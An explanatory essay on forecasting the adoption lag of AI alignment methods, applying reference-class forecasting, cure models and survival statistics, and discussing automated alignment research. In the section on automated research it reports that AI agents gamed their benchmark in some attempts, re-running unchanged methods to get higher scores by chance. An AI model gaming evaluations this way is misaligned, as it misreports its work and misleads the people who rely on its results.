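Someone predicting the uptake of an alignment method could use reference-class forecasting, a standard procedure in planning. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects go over budget, describes three steps in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006). The forecaster chooses a class of similar past cases, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new case in that distribution. Flyvbjerg says the class must be broad enough to support statistics but narrow enough for its members to be truly comparable.

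The method corrects for optimism. Flyvbjerg retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story of joining a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that it would take 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled similar teams. About 40 per cent had given up, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Kahneman's team finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

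Researchers predicting the uptake of their own alignment method are in much the same position. Many people who work on alignment know the idea as the "outside view". LessWrong, a website where many of them write, illustrates it with Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but on average finished one day before it.

The seventeen-year figure looks like a ready-made outside view. Its construction suggests seven working rules for forecasters, which apply whichever past cases they use.

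### Name the start and end points first

A forecaster who uses the seventeen-year estimate to predict when a method will first appear in a released model has changed both the start and the end of the interval being measured.

For alignment, it helps to choose events that an outsider can check later, such as the first public paper and the first system card that names the method. Learning from human preferences took about a year and a half longer to reach three of five leading developers than to reach its first product, so a forecaster can't substitute the lag to one end point for the lag to the other.

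The forecaster should also decide in advance whether to count doubtful cases, such as Google's partial use of Constitutional AI for Gemini. Someone who waits until the forecast falls due will be tempted to choose the answer that makes it right.

### Separate "whether" from "when"

The seventeen-year figure covers only practices that succeeded, whereas Kahneman's expert estimated both the chance of success and the time it takes. His answers imply that a similar team had almost no chance of finishing within five years and about a 60 per cent chance of finishing within ten. A forecast of uptake can combine the two parts in the same way:

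*F*(*t*) = *p* × *G*(*t*)

Here *F*(*t*) is the chance that developers have adopted a method *t* years after publication, and *p* is the chance that they ever will. *G*(*t*) is the chance that they adopt it within *t* years, given that they ever do. Medical statisticians call this a mixture cure model, because some patients are cured and never relapse. *A Bayesian Mixture Cure Rate Model for Estimating Short-Term and Long-Term Recidivism* applies it to people released from prison, some of whom never go back.

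The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that *p* is 0.3 and that the lag follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for waiting times because it allows many short waits and a few very long ones. Let its median be 2 years and its spread, sigma, be 1, so that about two thirds of lags fall between 9 months and 5½ years. For year 3, *G* is 0.66, so:

*F*(3) = 0.3 × 0.66 = 0.20

A forecaster who looked only at the lag would say 66 per cent instead of 20. The formula also shows how to revise the forecast if nobody has adopted the method by year 3:

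Chance of ever being adopted = 0.3 × (1 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.13

| Years since publication | Adopted by then, if ever adopted | Adopted by then | Chance of ever being adopted, if still unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 7% | 24% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 18% |
| 3 | 66% | 20% | 13% |
| 5 | 82% | 25% | 7% |
| 10 | 95% | 28% | 2% |

In this example, getting *p* right matters more than getting the lag right. Doubling *p* to 0.6 raises the forecast for year 3 from 20 to 39 per cent, while halving the median lag to one year raises it only to 26 per cent.

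Nobody has measured *p* for alignment methods, but it probably falls as the alignment tax rises. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are also more likely to adopt a safety technique that is simple to implement. The argument is plausible, although it favours the paper's own technique, which adds artificial documents to a model's existing training data.

A low *p* need not mean that developers are ignoring good work. *Surgical implementation gap* found that when surgeons in England did not follow a trial's findings, decision-makers had still considered the evidence and often had plausible reasons not to act on it alone. A developer might likewise pass over a sound method because a better one has appeared.

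### Use a distribution, not an average

In the example above, the average lag is 3.3 years, but half of the adopted methods take 2 years or less. The middle half take between 1 and 4 years, and one in ten takes more than 7. A forecaster who knew only the average could not put a probability on year 3.

The chance of a short lag depends on the spread of the distribution as well as its median. If seventeen years were the median of a lognormal distribution, the chance of a lag of three years or less would be about 1 in 4,000 with a sigma of 0.5, 4 per cent with a sigma of 1, and 12 per cent with a sigma of 1.5. The measured lags in medicine range from months to decades, so a forecaster who uses them should use the full range rather than a single figure.

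### Keep the methods that nobody has adopted yet

Any record of alignment methods will contain censored cases, as Balas and Boren's nine procedures did. A forecaster who drops the censored cases will make adoption look faster and more certain than it is.

The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. At each adoption, the forecaster counts the methods that were unused and under observation just before it, then calculates the share that remained unused. Multiplying the shares up to a given time gives the estimated proportion still unused at that time. The table uses five invented methods.

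| Years since publication | What happens | Unused and under observation just before | Share remaining unused | Estimated proportion still unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers adopt method A | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 2 | Record of method B ends, still unused | 4 | No adoption | 80% |
| 3 | Developers adopt method C | 3 | 2/3 | 53% |
| 4 | Developers adopt method D | 2 | 1/2 | 27% |
| 7 | Record of method E ends, still unused | 1 | No adoption | 27% |

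B appeared only two years before the count, so its record ends at two years. It still contributes to the estimate as one of the five methods that could have been adopted in year 1. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is that developers adopt 73 per cent of methods by year 4. Leaving out B and E would give 100 per cent, and treating B as a permanent failure would give 60 per cent. The median lag is four years on that estimate, but three if only the adopted methods count.

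The estimate assumes that a method whose record ends early has the same prospects of adoption as the others. This is doubtful for alignment, because the methods with short records are the newest, and developers may now adopt methods faster or slower than they used to.

The flat end of the curve, 27 per cent here, may not be the share of methods that developers will never adopt, because it depends entirely on method E, which developers might adopt next year. *A Comparison between Cure Model and Recursive Partitioning*, a study of breast cancer survival, explains that the plateau estimates this share if follow-up is long enough. *A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models* (2022) adds that follow-up must continue well past the time when the events occur.

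Even a longer record may not settle the matter. Sanjiv Jaggia, an economist, used simulated data in *Identifiability of the misspecified split hazard models* to show that a group in which some members never have the event can look the same as a group whose members differ only in speed. *survextrap*, which describes software for extending survival curves, notes that the same curve also arises if every member faces the same chance of the event and that chance fades towards zero. A forecaster of alignment uptake therefore has to estimate *p* partly by judgement, and should show how the forecast changes with *p*.

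### Don't add stages that depend on one another

The links in Balas and Boren's chain of delays depended on one another, and a forecaster can make a similar but subtler mistake with alignment methods.

Where the dates exist, it is safer to time the whole interval to adoption by half of developers on the same methods than to add stages timed on different ones. For learning from human preferences, about 18 months passed between OpenAI's announcement and the latest date for use by three of the five developers. Other methods have since reached their first product in about four months. The sum, about 22 months, may be too low an estimate of when half of developers adopt a method. Anthropic and Google had people who knew learning from human preferences from the 2017 paper, and could prepare while OpenAI was still working on its first product. If OpenAI had finished sooner, the others might have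 taken longer to follow.

### Say what is being counted

A smooth S-shaped curve is a poor guide to uptake among a small group of AI developers. Vaccine uptake can rise smoothly because millions of people receive the vaccine one by one, but uptake among five developers can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent, and the third adopter takes it past half.

Suppose each of five developers has a 20 per cent chance of using a method within three years. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three of them use it is about 6 per cent. If they copy one another so closely that all or none use it, the chance is 20 per cent. Average uptake is 20 per cent in both cases, so the chance that uptake passes half depends on how much the developers influence one another. If thousands of doctors each had the same 20 per cent chance and decided independently, uptake would almost certainly be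 close to 20 per cent, well short of half.

The result also depends on whether the forecaster counts developers, models or users. If only one of five developers adopts a method, applies it to every model it offers and serves half of all users, uptake is 20 per cent of developers but 50 per cent of users. If that developer applies the method to only one of its ten models, uptake is still 20 per cent of developers but might be a tiny share of users.

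Economists who study the spread of technology distinguish how many adopt it (the extensive margin) from how much each adopter uses it (the intensive margin). In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo trace the S-shaped diffusion curve back to Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of how American farmers took up hybrid corn. They also report an earlier finding that a technology's evolution in a country does not usually follow that curve once intensity of use is included.

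### Date the evidence

Technologies used to spread more slowly. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with newer technologies adopted faster. Fink and colleagues studied 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years, but the lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 for those from after 2000. A forecaster who applied the 41-year average to a recent technology would overestimate its adoption lag by a factor of nearly three.

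Some of the fall may reflect the short record of new technologies, because nothing invented after 2000 could yet have a recorded lag of 50 years. These lags also run from invention to a country's adoption, so the 15 years cannot be compared directly with Balas and Boren's estimate.

But an old estimate is not always out of date. The five cancer practices took about as long as Balas and Boren's procedures, so a forecaster has to check whether the lag has changed.

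### Does automated research shorten the lag?

Alignment research may be getting faster because AI systems now do some of it. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* examined whether language models could help align their own successors. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) described a larger experiment, in which AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given ten well-known failures to reduce, such as deception and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong).

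Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on small models with about 30 minutes of training each, and shared their scores. For every failure, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop ideas, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, or 8.6 hours on the four failures for which a human idea improved the model's safety score and preserved its general abilities. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts.

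This is good evidence that agents can shorten the search for a fix when a benchmark can score it, but there is much less evidence on adoption. In the most relevant test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Training on that data closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. Chen and colleagues do not report that any released model uses the agents' methods, and Anthropic says it plans further study of such training on production-grade models.

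Faster research may not change the lag measured from publication. Suppose researchers take 12 months to find a fix and a developer takes another 4 months to deploy it. If AI agents cut the search to one month, the lag from noticing the problem falls from 16 months to 5. The lag from the first public paper stays at 4 months, because the search happens before publication.

Automated research could still speed up or slow down adoption. The winning method for Opus 4.8 needed only about 2,400 training examples, and a method that needs so little data is easier to adopt. But someone has to check the agents' work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often re-running an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

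Checking is harder for problems without a benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents and people may both miss systematic errors in such work and become falsely confident that a model is aligned. A careful developer would check for longer, which lengthens the lag, while a careless one might adopt a faulty method quickly. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on failures that appear only over days of work, because each experiment takes much longer.

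A rapid increase in new methods could also lower *p*. If developers can test and adopt only ten methods a year, they will use 20 per cent of new methods when researchers publish 50 a year, and 2 per cent when researchers publish 500. For now, a forecaster has reason to expect faster research on failures that are easy to measure, but has no data to justify shortening the adoption lag.

### The case for starting from seventeen years

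A forecaster could reasonably distrust the short lags in alignment's own record, because the first companies to use these methods had helped invent them and gave up little by adopting them. The list includes few cases of companies adopting a burdensome method that university researchers had invented without them. Medicine has many such cases, since most doctors have to adopt treatments that other people invented and tested.

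The absence of seventeen-year lags from alignment's record also shows very little, since no method for today's language models is that old.

Another reason to take the outside view is Flyvbjerg's argument that it helps most with projects that the people involved have never attempted before, because they are most optimistic about those. On this view, even an imperfect reference class from medicine is a useful check on inventors who expect everyone to adopt their method within months. They would at least have to explain why adoption should take so much less than seventeen years.

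### Why it is a poor starting point

Flyvbjerg also says that the right reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and he requires its members to be comparable. In medicine, thousands of clinicians must change their habits separately, and patients must turn up for the treatment. An AI company can change a model once and reach all its users. Learning from human preferences took about six years to reach three of five developers, which is shorter than any of the nine lags that Balas and Boren's method implies. This is a single successful case, but its end point is closer to that of the seventeen-year estimate than the first-use dates are.

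Forecasters can also use AI products as an outside reference class. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives lags for these products, and the next table compares them with the others.

| Reference class | Start point | End point | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine medical procedures (Balas and Boren) | Submission of a landmark trial | Half of eligible patients | 17 years |
| Technologies from after 2000 (Fink and colleagues) | Invention | Adoption by a country | 15 years |
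| AI systems in healthcare | Human-level accuracy in research | Widespread deployment | Often 3 to 5 years or more |
| AI coding assistants | Release | Widespread adoption by software developers | 1 to 4 years |
| Four quickly adopted alignment methods | First public paper | First documented use in a released model | About 4 months or less |

None of these reference classes closely matches alignment methods. Unlike most alignment methods, the healthcare systems need a regulator's approval. Programmers choose coding assistants to save time, and a safety method may not save any. The choice of class changes the forecast by a factor of fifty, so refining the seventeen years to sixteen or eighteen helps little.

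Seventeen years can still serve as the slow end of a forecast. Suppose that, in the earlier illustration, the forecaster gives equal weight to median lags of 2 and 17 years, each with a sigma of 1, and keeps *p* at 0.3. The chance of adoption by year 3 is then 10 per cent, down from 20 per cent with the 2-year median alone. The slow case should get little weight for a cheap method that a developer invented itself, and more for a costly one that needs other companies to take it up. Including the slow case also makes a delay weaker evidence that the method will never be adopted. If nobody has adopted it by year 3, the forecaster who used equal weights would put its chance of ever being adopted at 22 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for one who assumed that all lags were short.
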